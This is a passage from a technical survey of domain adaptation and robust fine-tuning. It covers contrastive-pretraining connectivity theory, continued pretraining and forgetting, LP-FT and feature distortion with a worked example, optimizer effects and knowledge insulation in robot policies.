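Only Noisy Student and SwAV clearly beat ERM, and only on Camelyon17 and FMoW, while CORAL and DANN never did. Faulty code is unlikely to explain these weak results, because every method except CORAL beat ERM when Sagawa and colleagues tested them on DomainNet's shift from photographs to sketches. On Camelyon17, ordinary augmentation had already raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, probably because random color changes imitate differences in staining between hospitals.

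iWildCam's unlabeled images came from 3,215 other cameras, none of them in the test set. They still contained useful information. ERM reached 44.0 when the team gave it the true labels for those images, so the methods failed to extract what was there.

The text datasets left less room for improvement. Even with true labels for the additional comments and reviews, ERM improved by only 2 to 3 points. Masked-word prediction gave no gain. The team suggests this is because BERT, the language model they started from, had probably already seen similar text, and because both datasets test neglected groups of people within a familiar domain. Pretraining also did little for such in-support shifts in Cohen-Wang's image experiments.

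Continued pretraining can help text models when the domain changes. In *How Useful is Continued Pre-Training for Generative Unsupervised Domain Adaptation?*, Uppaal, Li and Hu (2024) tested 40 pairs of domains, such as labeled clothing reviews and unlabeled film reviews. They trained T5, a model that generates text, to fill in hidden words from both domains, and then fine-tuned it on source labels. They compared this with UDAPTER, which makes the two domains' features more similar during fine-tuning. On product reviews the two methods scored about the same, at 89.3% and 89.0%. On sentence pairs from different genres, continued pretraining scored 74.1% and UDAPTER 70.2%, while training with labels from both domains scored 78.1%.

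To isolate the effect of the target text, one experiment varied the reviews used for hidden-word training. The model scored 76.5% on film reviews after training on clothing reviews alone, 82.3% after training on film reviews alone, and 83.3% after training on both. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the model learns part of the task without labels. To fill the gap in "I really ___ the movie, it was a fascinating watch," it has to learn that "fascinating" is praise. That would also explain why unlabeled reviews helped with sentiment in particular, where opinion words indicate the label.

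### Why the features need not match

CORAL, DANN and UDAPTER assume that features should look the same in both domains. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that contrastive pretraining works even when features differ between domains. A classifier predicting which domain an image came from had 8% error using features from contrastive pretraining on DomainNet, compared with 14% using DANN's features. Both methods had about the same accuracy on the target domain.

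The explanation depends on the augmentation in contrastive training. A tight crop of a clock sketch may show only a curved line, which could also belong to a butterfly sketch. Removing the color from a clock photograph may make it look like a sketch. Augmentation therefore connects some images to others, and training makes the representations of connected images more similar.

Suppose the data consists of four images, a clock and a butterfly, each as a sketch and as a photograph. Only the sketches have labels. Training draws two augmented views of one image, and the first looks like the clock sketch. With invented numbers, the other view then looks like

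- the clock sketch with probability 0.425,
- the clock photograph with probability 0.255 (same class, different domain),
- the butterfly sketch with probability 0.200 (same domain, different class),
- the butterfly photograph with probability 0.120 (both different).

The same numbers hold starting from any of the other images. In the simplified loss that Shen and colleagues analyze, training moves the dot product of two images' features toward the probability of their connection divided by the probability expected by chance, which is 0.25 here. For example, the dot product should be 1.02 for the clock sketch and the clock photograph, and 0.48 for the clock sketch and the butterfly photograph.

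If each image gets only three features, the network cannot match all these values exactly. It keeps the three strongest patterns in the connections. The strongest is the same for all four images and is useless for classification. Each of the others has a strength equal to the connections within its groups minus those between them:

- Clocks against butterflies: $(0.425+0.255)-(0.200+0.120)=0.36$.
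- Sketches against photographs: $(0.425+0.200)-(0.255+0.120)=0.25$.
- A mixed pattern that puts the clock sketch with the butterfly photograph: $(0.425+0.120)-(0.255+0.200)=0.09$.

The network drops the mixed pattern. The remaining features are the square roots of the strengths, so clocks lie at $+0.6$ and butterflies at $-0.6$ on a class axis, while sketches lie at $+0.5$ and photographs at $-0.5$ on a domain axis. Both sketches lie at the same point on the domain axis, so the widest-margin classifier between them uses only the class axis. It therefore labels both photographs correctly, even though they are far from the sketches.

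Swapping 0.255 and 0.120 makes the clock sketch connect more often to the butterfly photograph than to the clock photograph. The class pattern drops to 0.09 and the mixed pattern rises to 0.36. The network keeps the mixed pattern, the clock photograph ends up on the butterfly sketch's side, and the classifier gets both photographs wrong.

Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a connection between images of the same class in different domains, $\beta$ between images of different classes in the same domain, and $\gamma$ between images that differ in both class and domain. For a random-graph model of these connections, Shen's group proves that the target error of a linear head trained on source labels shrinks toward zero with more images if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both exceed $\gamma$ and connections within one class and domain are the most likely of all.

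### How well the account fits real data

The researchers estimated these connections by training a classifier to distinguish two groups of augmented images. It makes more mistakes when the groups are more connected. For DomainNet the estimates were 27.4 for $\alpha$, 32.9 for $\beta$ and 25.1 for $\gamma$, which satisfies the condition. A formula using only $\alpha/\gamma$ and $\beta/\gamma$, with two fitted exponents, predicted SwAV's target accuracy on 12 pairs of domains with an $R^2$ of 0.78. For the competing methods, the same kind of formula had an average $R^2$ of only 0.21.

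They also pretrained on only the images whose domain was easiest to recognize, which removed the images that connect the domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size. This is better evidence than the fitted formula because they changed the connections and saw accuracy fall.

The table gives target accuracy in percent, using the better of two augmentation settings for each of the first three methods. SENTRY is a self-training method. The last column shows accuracy with unlabeled images from additional domains added.

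| Benchmark | ERM | SENTRY | DANN | Contrastive pretraining | With further domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, 12 pairs | 37.7 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 44.9 | 51.7 |
| Living-17 (from ImageNet) | 63.3 | 75.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 82.0 |
| Entity-30 (from ImageNet) | 52.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 | 62.0 | 65.9 |
| STL to CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 75.4 | – |

Contrastive pretraining matched or beat the specialized methods. But in the SwAV experiments, pretraining started from scratch on source and target images together, and the other methods had no ImageNet pretraining either. The results therefore show how much unlabeled target data helps a model with no earlier pretraining. A modern pretrained backbone may already have learned most of what that data would teach it.

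Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, used the theory to explain why pretraining helps on one WILDS dataset and not on another. Contrastive pretraining, followed by training the head and then the whole network, raised accuracy at Camelyon17's new hospitals from 65.2% to 91.4%. On iWildCam it raised macro F1 only from 30.4 to 31.2. Camelyon17 satisfied the condition, with estimates of 0.160 for $\alpha$, 0.198 for $\beta$ and 0.152 for $\gamma$. On iWildCam the estimates were 0.116, 0.071 and 0.076, so $\beta$ was slightly below $\gamma$.

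The fit is weaker than it looks. The ratio $\alpha/\gamma$ is 1.53 on iWildCam and 1.05 on Camelyon17, and Shen's fitted formula gives this ratio far more weight than $\beta/\gamma$, so it would predict the larger benefit on iWildCam. The formula was fitted to DomainNet and may not apply to camera traps, but connectivity estimates do not yet look reliable enough for a team to predict whether pretraining will help.

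Qu and Xie's remedy is to pretrain with generic augmentation and then fine-tune with augmentation designed for the particular shift. For camera traps, they cut out the labeled animals and paste them onto backgrounds from other cameras that have recorded the same species. This beat the previous best ResNet-50 result on iWildCam by 0.9%. The method requires knowing how the domains differ, which is often possible with hospital stains or camera backgrounds but harder with text.

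### Small target sets and familiar images

All these studies had large unlabeled collections, but a specialist may have only a thousand images. In *DIET-CP*, Rodas, Montesino and colleagues (2025) adapted DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE with at most 1,000 target images. Their objective treats every image as its own class and trains the network to identify each image despite cropping and color changes. They updated only a new head and the last two blocks of the backbone, which took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor. The table gives the F1 scores of linear probes trained on target labels, before and after adaptation.

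| Target images | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, average of nine sets | 71.5 → 76.3 | 74.8 → 79.2 | 60.6 → 69.0 |
| Galaxies | 49.3 → 64.3 | 57.4 → 63.0 | 27.0 → 38.9 |
| Aircraft | 43.5 → 38.5 | 61.0 → 48.6 | 6.8 → 11.5 |
| Food | 73.5 → 65.3 | 77.6 → 69.0 | 10.4 → 21.1 |

The strong DINO models gained accuracy on medical and galaxy images but lost 5 to 12 points on images of aircraft and food, which resemble the everyday photographs in their pretraining data. Both tasks require distinguishing about 100 similar classes, and a thousand images may be enough to disrupt what the models had learned without replacing it. MAE's accuracy on these tasks started so low that it could not fall much. Rodas and colleagues have no way to predict without labels whether their method will help. This is a serious gap for domain adaptation, where there are no target labels to reveal a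 loss.

Pretraining on target images alone can sometimes compete with using a large general model. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports that several self-supervised methods trained on EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning DINOv2's weights.

Gains are smaller for segmentation. Ebouky, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Semantic Segmentation with Continual Self-Supervised Pre-training*, froze a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained only adapters, small added layers, on 2,500 to 20,000 target images. Their objective, GLARE, rewards consistent features at the level of the whole image, its regions and its patches. This continued pretraining raised segmentation scores after fine-tuning on target labels by 0.2 to 0.6 points on four datasets. On LoveDA, a set of aerial images, the score rose from 50.9 to 51.5.

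When the team trained all the weights with GLARE on LoveDA's 2,522 images, the score fell to 12.7, below the 29.8 of a network that started from random weights. Full training with two other objectives changed the score little, so the drop depends on the objective as well as the number of weights trained. Adapters do not always prevent a drop. A DINO model that continued training with DINO's own objective fell from 50.3 to 28.4 with adapters.

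### What the model forgets

Continued pretraining can improve a model in the target domain while making it worse elsewhere. In Gururangan's study, RoBERTa's loss on text like its original pretraining data rose from 1.19 to 1.63 after continued pretraining on biomedical papers, 1.82 after computer science papers and 2.07 after reviews. It rose to 1.33 even after news articles, which RoBERTa had already trained on. This increase is acceptable in a model meant for a single domain but not in a general assistant.

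Continued pretraining on plain documents can make a chat model unable to answer questions, because the model learned to follow instructions after its original pretraining and plain documents contain no instructions. Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025), in *IKnow*, continued pretraining two small chat models on the documents they would later be asked about. On news articles, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters scored 34.7 before this training and 0.2 after ordinary next-word prediction that updated all its weights. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer, so the model had stopped giving usable answers.

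This was the only collapse in eight such runs. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, the same training raised Llama's score to 37.2. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the documents as exercises in the chat format, such as restoring a missing phrase or listing the relations in a sentence. Training on these exercises beat next-word prediction in 19 of 24 comparisons, though one of them lowered Llama's score to 28.1 with LoRA. Each experiment ran once, so small differences mean little.

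Continued pretraining can also fail to help on the domain it targets. In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining six models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 406 million words of Italian medical text, including emergency-room records. They then fine-tuned each model on labeled Italian medical tasks and compared it with the same model fine-tuned without the continued pretraining. The table gives the average score over five kinds of task.

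| Model | Fine-tuning only | Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, base | 55.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B, chat | 56.8 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 49.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 59.0 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, base | 61.9 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, chat | 63.9 | 57.9 |

Five of the six models did worse after continued pretraining. The cause is unclear, but the team chose the learning rate by the pretraining loss, which measures how well the model fits the medical text, not what else it forgets. The study provides little evidence about new domains because the team tested only the best version of each chat model on the six held-out datasets. Only one of those three versions had continued pretraining, and the team did not directly compare it with a version without it.

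According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the usual way to preserve performance outside the target domain is replay, which mixes general text into the later training. Replay can also improve performance in the target domain. In experiments with code and mathematics, *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that mixing specialized and general data beat using specialized data alone, both on the target task and on general text, though the models had only 70 and 160 million parameters. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that replay made target data up to 1.87 times as efficient, and recommends it especially for domains that are scarce in the pretraining data.

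Replay requires the original training data or something like it, and companies often keep that data private. *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026), which describes a shopping search system, instead trains the adapted model to reproduce the original model's outputs. Another option is to average the new weights with the old ones, which requires no data.

The form of the update also matters. *GAIN* (2026) compares LoRA with a method that only scales the model's existing features, adapting models of up to 70 billion parameters to eight text domains in sequence. LoRA worsened performance on the earlier domains by 18 to 36%, while scaling improved it by 7 to 13%. Scaling cannot create new features, so it may fall short on the most unfamiliar domains. It came within 3 points of LoRA when adapting an English-only model to German, but nobody has yet tried it on a language with an entirely different vocabulary.

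## Why full fine-tuning loses robustness, and linear probing first

Fully fine-tuning CLIP on DomainBed's datasets lowered its accuracy on hidden domains. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tracked this kind of loss over successive epochs (passes through the training data).

The team fine-tuned pretrained networks on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and measured their effective robustness on shifted versions of those datasets after every epoch. Most of the networks were ResNets that Google had pretrained on ImageNet, the 14-million-image version of ImageNet, or JFT-300M.

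Networks trained from random weights stayed close to the usual line between ID and OOD accuracy throughout training. Pretrained networks rose above the line, were furthest above it partway through fine-tuning, and then fell back toward it. Their OOD accuracy kept rising as they fell back, but more slowly than their ID accuracy predicted, so OOD accuracy alone would not have shown the change.

Larger networks and larger pretraining sets gave higher peaks in effective robustness. The amount left after fine-tuning depended on the test set. For example, one network pretrained on JFT had none left on ImageNet-V2 but some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

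The robust networks also got different images right than the standard models did. Every standard ImageNet model misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, and the best robust network classified a tenth of these, 237 images, correctly. Andreassen and colleagues looked through them and found no pattern.

They then tried to prevent the loss of robustness, and forgetting was an obvious possible cause. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. When they kept ImageNet images in the training mix, it retained 63%, but its effective robustness did not improve. Changing the order of easy and hard examples did not help either, nor did starting from the pretrained ImageNet head instead of a new one.

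### Feature distortion in a two-layer model

Kumar and colleagues proposed that full fine-tuning loses robustness because the head and the backbone change at the same time. They analyzed a network with two linear layers, $f(x) = v^\top B x$. The backbone $B$ is a matrix that turns $d$ input numbers into $k$ features, and the head $v$ holds $k$ weights. The correct output is always $v_\star^\top B_\star x$, where $B_\star$ and $v_\star$ are the ideal backbone and head. Pretraining has produced a backbone $B_0$ close to $B_\star$, so the features are good in both domains and only the head remains to be learned.

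The training inputs are the rows of a matrix $X$, and $Y$ holds their correct answers. These inputs vary in only some directions of the input space. Fine-tuning minimizes the squared error $\|XB^\top v - Y\|^2$, whose gradient with respect to the backbone is

$$2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

Because the expression ends in $X$, every backbone update is a combination of training inputs. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then $Xu = 0$ and the feature $Bu$ never changes. Features along the training directions do change, and Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

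Cohen-Wang et al. used the same fact about a one-layer classifier, that training leaves the good starting weights unchanged, to explain why pretraining helps on unfamiliar inputs. With two layers, training can do harm because a single head has to fit both the features that training has changed and those it has not.

### A worked example

Suppose the true function is $y = x_1 + x_2$ and the pretrained backbone is $B = (1,1)/\sqrt2 \approx (0.707, 0.707)$, so its one feature is proportional to $y$. The only training example is $(1,0)$ with $y=1$. The target domain contains points such as $(0,1)$, where $y$ is also 1.

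Linear probing keeps $B$ fixed and fits the head $v$ so that $0.707\,v = 1$. This gives $v = \sqrt2$ and $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, which is correct for every input.

Full fine-tuning starts from a head of zero and updates everything. Write $B_1$ and $B_2$ for the two backbone weights. The model's output on the training point is $vB_1$, so the loss is $(vB_1 - 1)^2$. With very small steps, the weights change at the rates

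$$\dot v = -2(vB_1 - 1)B_1, \qquad \dot B_1 = -2(vB_1 - 1)\,v.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $B_1$ makes the right-hand sides equal. So $v^2$ and $B_1^2$ grow at the same rate, and $v^2 - B_1^2$ keeps its starting value of $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. $B_2$ does not appear in the loss, so it stays at 0.707.

Training ends when $vB_1 = 1$. Together with $B_1^2 = v^2 + 0.5$, this gives $v \approx 0.884$ and $B_1 \approx 1.132$. At $(0,1)$ the model predicts $0.884 \times 0.707 \approx 0.625$, but the true value is 1.

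The feature for $(1,0)$ has grown from 0.707 to 1.132, so a smaller head is enough to fit it. That head is too small for $(0,1)$, whose feature is still 0.707. Stopping earlier would not help. The head only grows during training, so the prediction at $(0,1)$ is below 0.625 at every earlier step.

LP-FT first finds the head $\sqrt2$ by linear probing, then starts full fine-tuning from there. The loss is already zero, so the gradient is zero, the weights don't change, and the model stays correct everywhere.

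### The lower bound on target error

Theorem 3.3 in the paper says that fine-tuning has this problem in general. At every moment $t$ of fine-tuning, the error in the target domain satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{ood}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

- $L_{ood}$ is the average squared error on target inputs.
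- $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over target inputs, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is its smallest singular value. It is positive only if target inputs vary in every direction, including those missing from the training data.
- $R_0$ is the set of directions to which the pretrained features respond, and $S^\perp$ the set of directions perpendicular to all training inputs. The cosine of the largest angle between them is zero if some direction in $R_0$ lies entirely within the span of the training data.
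- $k$ is the number of features.
- $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ measures how badly the starting head $v_0$ matches the ideal one. It is zero for a perfect head and usually large for a random one.
- $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ is the ideal model written as one vector of weights.
- $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained backbone.

The theorem requires more input dimensions than the example has, so we add a third input that does not affect $y$ and let target inputs vary equally in every direction. Then $\varphi = 2$, $\|w_\star\| = \sqrt2$, the cosine is 0.707 and $\epsilon$ is zero. The bound is 0.24, and $\sqrt{L_{ood}}$ after fine-tuning is 0.375.

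The proof generalizes the coupling between the head $v$ and $B_1$ in the example. To predict correctly at $(0,1)$, $v$ would have to reach $\sqrt2$. Since $v^2 - B_1^2$ stays at $-0.5$, $B_1$ would then be 1.58 and the prediction at the training point would be 2.24 instead of 1, so fine-tuning cannot get both directions right.

Oddly, worse pretrained features weaken the bound. Kumar and colleagues explain that the backbone's own error and the error added by fine-tuning could in principle cancel, though they think this is very unlikely.

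They also prove that linear probing's target error becomes negligible relative to fine-tuning's as the pretrained backbone approaches the ideal one. In the source domain, fine-tuning has lower error because it can correct slightly wrong features, while no linear head can fit the labels exactly using them.

LP-FT is meant to get both benefits. Probing makes $\varphi$ small, and fine-tuning then adjusts the features without moving them far. The proof for LP-FT covers only perfect pretrained features, where linear probing alone would do just as well. The case that matters in practice is imperfect features, and there the argument depends on experiments.

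### Results on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten distribution shifts. They used a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet, a CLIP ResNet-50 for DomainNet, and ResNet-50s pretrained with MoCo on unlabeled images for the rest. They chose learning rates and stopping times using source data. Entity-30 and Living-17 group ImageNet classes into broader categories, and their target domains contain new subtypes, such as polar bears when the training bears were black bears and sloth bears. The table gives accuracy in percent.

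| Trained on → tested on | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 → new subtypes | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 → new subtypes | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet sketches → other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW, North America → Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
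| ImageNet → V2, R, Sketch and A (average) | 48.1 | 58.1 | about 60.5 |
| **Average of all ten shifts** | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| **Average ID accuracy** | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

Full fine-tuning was two points more accurate than linear probing in-domain but seven points less accurate out-of-domain. The loss was 24 points on DomainNet and 18 points each on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Full fine-tuning was more accurate than probing on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which closely resemble the source data.

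LP-FT has the best average in both rows. When checkpoints had the same CIFAR-10 accuracy, 97.2%, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and full fine-tuning scored 81.8%, so LP-FT's lead does not come only from being a better model overall.

LP-FT's lead over linear probing is smaller and less consistent. On Entity-30, LP-FT was slightly behind, though within the margin of error. On Living-17, linear probing alone beat it by about 1.5 points out-of-domain, with both ResNet-50 and vision transformer CLIP backbones.

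A weak point in the ImageNet comparison is that the team searched learning rates ten times lower for LP-FT's second stage than for full fine-tuning. They found the results were not very sensitive to the learning rate, but Hwang's group later found that a much lower rate, together with a different optimizer, removed most of the damage to a CLIP model.

### Evidence for the mechanism

Stopping full fine-tuning at the best time did not close its gap with linear probing, as would be expected if the problem were simply overfitting to the source domain. Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping time for both methods using the target test data itself. Full fine-tuning improved to 61.3% on average, still below linear probing's 67.1%. It beat linear probing only on FMoW.

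They also measured how far each image's features moved during training. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of source images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. LP-FT moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009. Across five datasets and both methods, source features moved further than target features in nine of the ten comparisons, and the exception was full fine-tuning on FMoW.

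In the two-layer model, features perpendicular to the training data do not move. In the real network, target features moved only 11% less than source features, presumably because source and target photographs share most of their directions. The gap has the predicted sign but is too small to prove that distortion caused the loss of accuracy. Better evidence is that changing only the head's initialization cut feature movement by a factor of 17 or more and raised target accuracy by almost five points.

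### When probing does not help

The theory requires good pretrained features and a large difference between the domains, and Kumar and colleagues tested what happens without each condition. With an older MoCo backbone that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on Living-17's new subtypes, 71% to 66%. They tested the second condition with CIFAR-10.1, which hardly differs from CIFAR-10. Andreassen's group also tested on CIFAR-10.1, which may be why reusing the ImageNet head made no difference.

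*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite ranking on a large shift. It compares seven fine-tuning strategies across six training domains, including photographs, infographics and quick drawings. Linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness, 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, 73%. The paper describes photographs as the domain closest to the pretraining data, so the pretrained features may have been poor for drawings. Kumar and colleagues did not expect probing to win with weaker features, and they used CLIP for DomainNet because ImageNet pretraining alone gives low accuracy there.

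Other ways of protecting the features recovered part of the lost accuracy. On Living-17, full fine-tuning reached 77.7%. Using a learning rate ten times higher for the head raised this to 80.4%, penalizing changes to the backbone's weights gave 80.0%, and freezing the backbone while training a second network beside it gave 81.0%. LP-FT reached 82.6%.

### The size of the head

Probing changes the head's size as well as its direction. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, show why this matters. They use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a network's output as a linear function of small changes in its weights. Let $V_0$ be the head when fine-tuning starts, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\delta_i$ the gap between the correct label of example $i$ and the predicted probabilities, and $\Theta(x, x_i)$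 a matrix describing how strongly a feature update on example $i$ affects the features of $x$. Then

$$\text{change in features} = \eta\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,V_0^\top\delta_i,$$

$$\text{resulting change in output} = \eta\sum_i V_0\,\Theta(x,x_i)\,V_0^\top\delta_i.$$

The head appears once in the first formula and twice in the second, so doubling it doubles the movement of the features in one step but quadruples the effect on the output. A model with a large head can therefore fit the labels while its features barely move. Probing first also reduces feature movement by shrinking $\delta_i$, because the model already predicts fairly well when fine-tuning starts.

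Probing makes the head large because only the head can change to reduce the loss. During full fine-tuning, changes to the backbone also reduce the loss, so the head hardly grows. In RoBERTa, on a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the size of the head was about 0.8 after full fine-tuning and 31 after probing. The features moved by 21.2 during full fine-tuning and by 3.3 during LP-FT.

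The researchers also rescaled the head before fine-tuning, by factors from 0.1 to 100. Features almost always changed less with a larger head, even when the head was random. So part of LP-FT's protection comes from the size of the head and doesn't require the head to be correct.

However, LP-FT produced a more overconfident model than full fine-tuning on the same dataset. The largest gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 64 points for LP-FT and 53 for full fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant chosen on validation data reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points, respectively.

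After training on Amazon reviews, the models classified sentiment in three other collections with an average accuracy of 49.8% for linear probing, 56.4% for full fine-tuning, 57.1% for LP-FT and 58.3% for LoRA. Differences below two points are within the variation between runs, so LP-FT's 0.7-point gain over full fine-tuning is weak support for the claim that it makes language models more robust. Linear probing alone did badly, which suggests that RoBERTa's frozen features were not good enough for the task.

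### Simple features and shortcuts

Protecting pretrained features does not stop a model from relying on the wrong ones. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) argue in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* that fine-tuning also suffers from simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to use the easiest feature that predicts the label.

They tested this with "dominoes", pictures that pair a CIFAR-10 image with a handwritten digit. During training, the digit matched the image's class 95%, 99% or 100% of the time, so a model could score well by using the digit and ignoring the image. The test used STL images with random digits. All the methods except training from scratch started from a MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

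| Method | Digit matched in 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 18.2 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| Linear probing | 79.1 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| LP-FT | 84.2 | 78.1 | 75.5 |

With full fine-tuning, the model quickly learned to rely on the digit. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) was best when 5% of the training pictures broke the pattern. With fewer exceptions, the fine-tuning stage made the model slightly worse than the linear probe it started from.

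Cohen-Wang's group, by contrast, saw no benefit from probing first when a color tint revealed the class. Perhaps a linear head can read a tint from pretrained features more easily than a digit, in which case probing would pick up the shortcut at the start. Trivedi and colleagues similarly argue that if the probe already reaches a low loss using a simple feature, fine-tuning may have no gradient left to correct the probe's reliance on it.

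They therefore made the probing stage harder, for example by perturbing the features in the direction that most changes the prediction. This raised LP-FT's average accuracy on CIFAR-10's two shifted test sets from 86.8% to 89.0%, but made almost no difference on DomainNet and Living-17.

Trivedi's team found less benefit from plain LP-FT (linear probing, then full fine-tuning) than the original study did. On those CIFAR-10 test sets, full fine-tuning averaged 87.5% and LP-FT 86.8%. In the original study, Kumar's group had started from the same kind of backbone and measured 87% for full fine-tuning and 92% for LP-FT. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Trivedi's team found full fine-tuning ahead by five points.

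Trivedi and colleagues also report that LP-FT worked acceptably on DomainNet and Living-17 only with very small learning rates and with the backbone's normalization layers frozen. Starting from a good head evidently does little to protect against large steps afterward. This sensitivity may be one reason LP-FT gained less than a point over ERM on DomainBed.

### The optimizer and the first layer

Large updates can also begin at the other end of the network. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compared two common optimizers, SGD and AdamW, on seven pretrained models and five distribution shifts. SGD uses one learning rate for all weights. AdamW divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large its gradients have been, so weights with consistently large gradients change less.

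Averaged over all models and shifts, AdamW reached 76.0% OOD accuracy and SGD 72.0%. In-domain, the gap was only about one percentage point. SGD did badly on vision transformers and ConvNeXt, where the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors, had much larger gradients than the other layers. On older ResNets, the two optimizers were about equal.

With SGD, freezing this first layer, which holds less than 1% of a vision transformer's weights, raised average OOD accuracy from 72.0% to 76.7%. For the largest CLIP model, fine-tuned on DomainNet sketches, accuracy on photographs rose from 60.8% to 93.1%. Freezing the layer did not help much with AdamW, as one would expect if AdamW already limits updates to that layer.

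Architecture mattered less than the pretraining optimizer. When the same ResNet was pretrained with each optimizer, its first layer had the outsized gradients only after AdamW pretraining, and fine-tuning that version with SGD gave worse OOD accuracy.

Combining first-layer freezing with probing first can improve results further, so the two methods seem to prevent partly different damage. Studies that fine-tune a modern transformer with plain SGD probably overestimate how much robustness full fine-tuning has to lose. The exception is when the source domain is close to the pretraining data. On Living-17, whose images come from ImageNet, several models pretrained on ImageNet did better with plain SGD.

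### New action modules in robot policies

Robotics developers face a similar problem when they adapt a vision-language model to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The adapted model can output movements as text-like tokens, but this is slow. One such model took about 750 milliseconds to produce a second of motion. Many developers therefore attach a small "action expert", a network that outputs continuous movements and, like a new classification head, starts from random weights.

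In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found that training a pretrained backbone together with an untrained expert slows learning and makes the model worse at following instructions. In one demonstration, they told the robot to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of trash instead. They attribute these problems, presumably correctly, to gradients from the expert disturbing the backbone.

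Models with a frozen backbone scored 0%. Vision-language models are not trained on robot data, so their features lack much of what the task needs. The first condition of the distortion theory therefore does not hold, and linear probing first would presumably fail for the same reason.

Their remedy, knowledge insulation, trains the two parts at the same time with different losses:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{token loss} + \alpha \times \text{action loss}.$$

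The token loss trains the backbone to predict movements written as tokens, along with ordinary text about images. The action loss, weighted by $\alpha$, trains the expert. The expert takes the backbone's features as input, but a stop-gradient keeps the action loss from changing the backbone.

*FineART* (2026), which presents a model for two-armed robots, derives that insulation makes the gradient of the action loss exactly zero for every backbone weight. The expert receives the backbone's internal values through a function $\mathrm{sg}(x)$, which returns $x$ unchanged when the model runs but counts as a constant when training computes derivatives. LP-FT lets the head's gradients through once the head is good, whereas insulation blocks them throughout training and relies on the token loss to adapt the features.

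Several later projects have adopted the technique. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for robots in scientific laboratories, blocks the same gradients because they made the model worse at following instructions and at locating rare instruments. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes insulation as a refinement that developers use across the main families of these models. None of this tests the distortion theorem directly, because an untrained expert could damage a backbone in ways other than changing some features and leaving others alone.

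## Interpolating the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models

Probing first and knowledge insulation both try to keep fine-tuning from damaging the backbone. Wortsman and colleagues instead let ordinary fine-tuning run its course and then move the model part of the way back. Their method, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), has two steps:

1. Start from a zero-shot model with weights $\theta_0$ and fine-tune it on the labeled source data. Call the new weights $\theta_1$.
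2. Choose a mixing coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and use the model with weights $(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1$.

Interpolation averages each weight separately, so a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.30 to 0.50 becomes 0.40 at $\alpha=0.5$. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the zero-shot model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run than either of them. Trying another value of $\alpha$ requires no further training.

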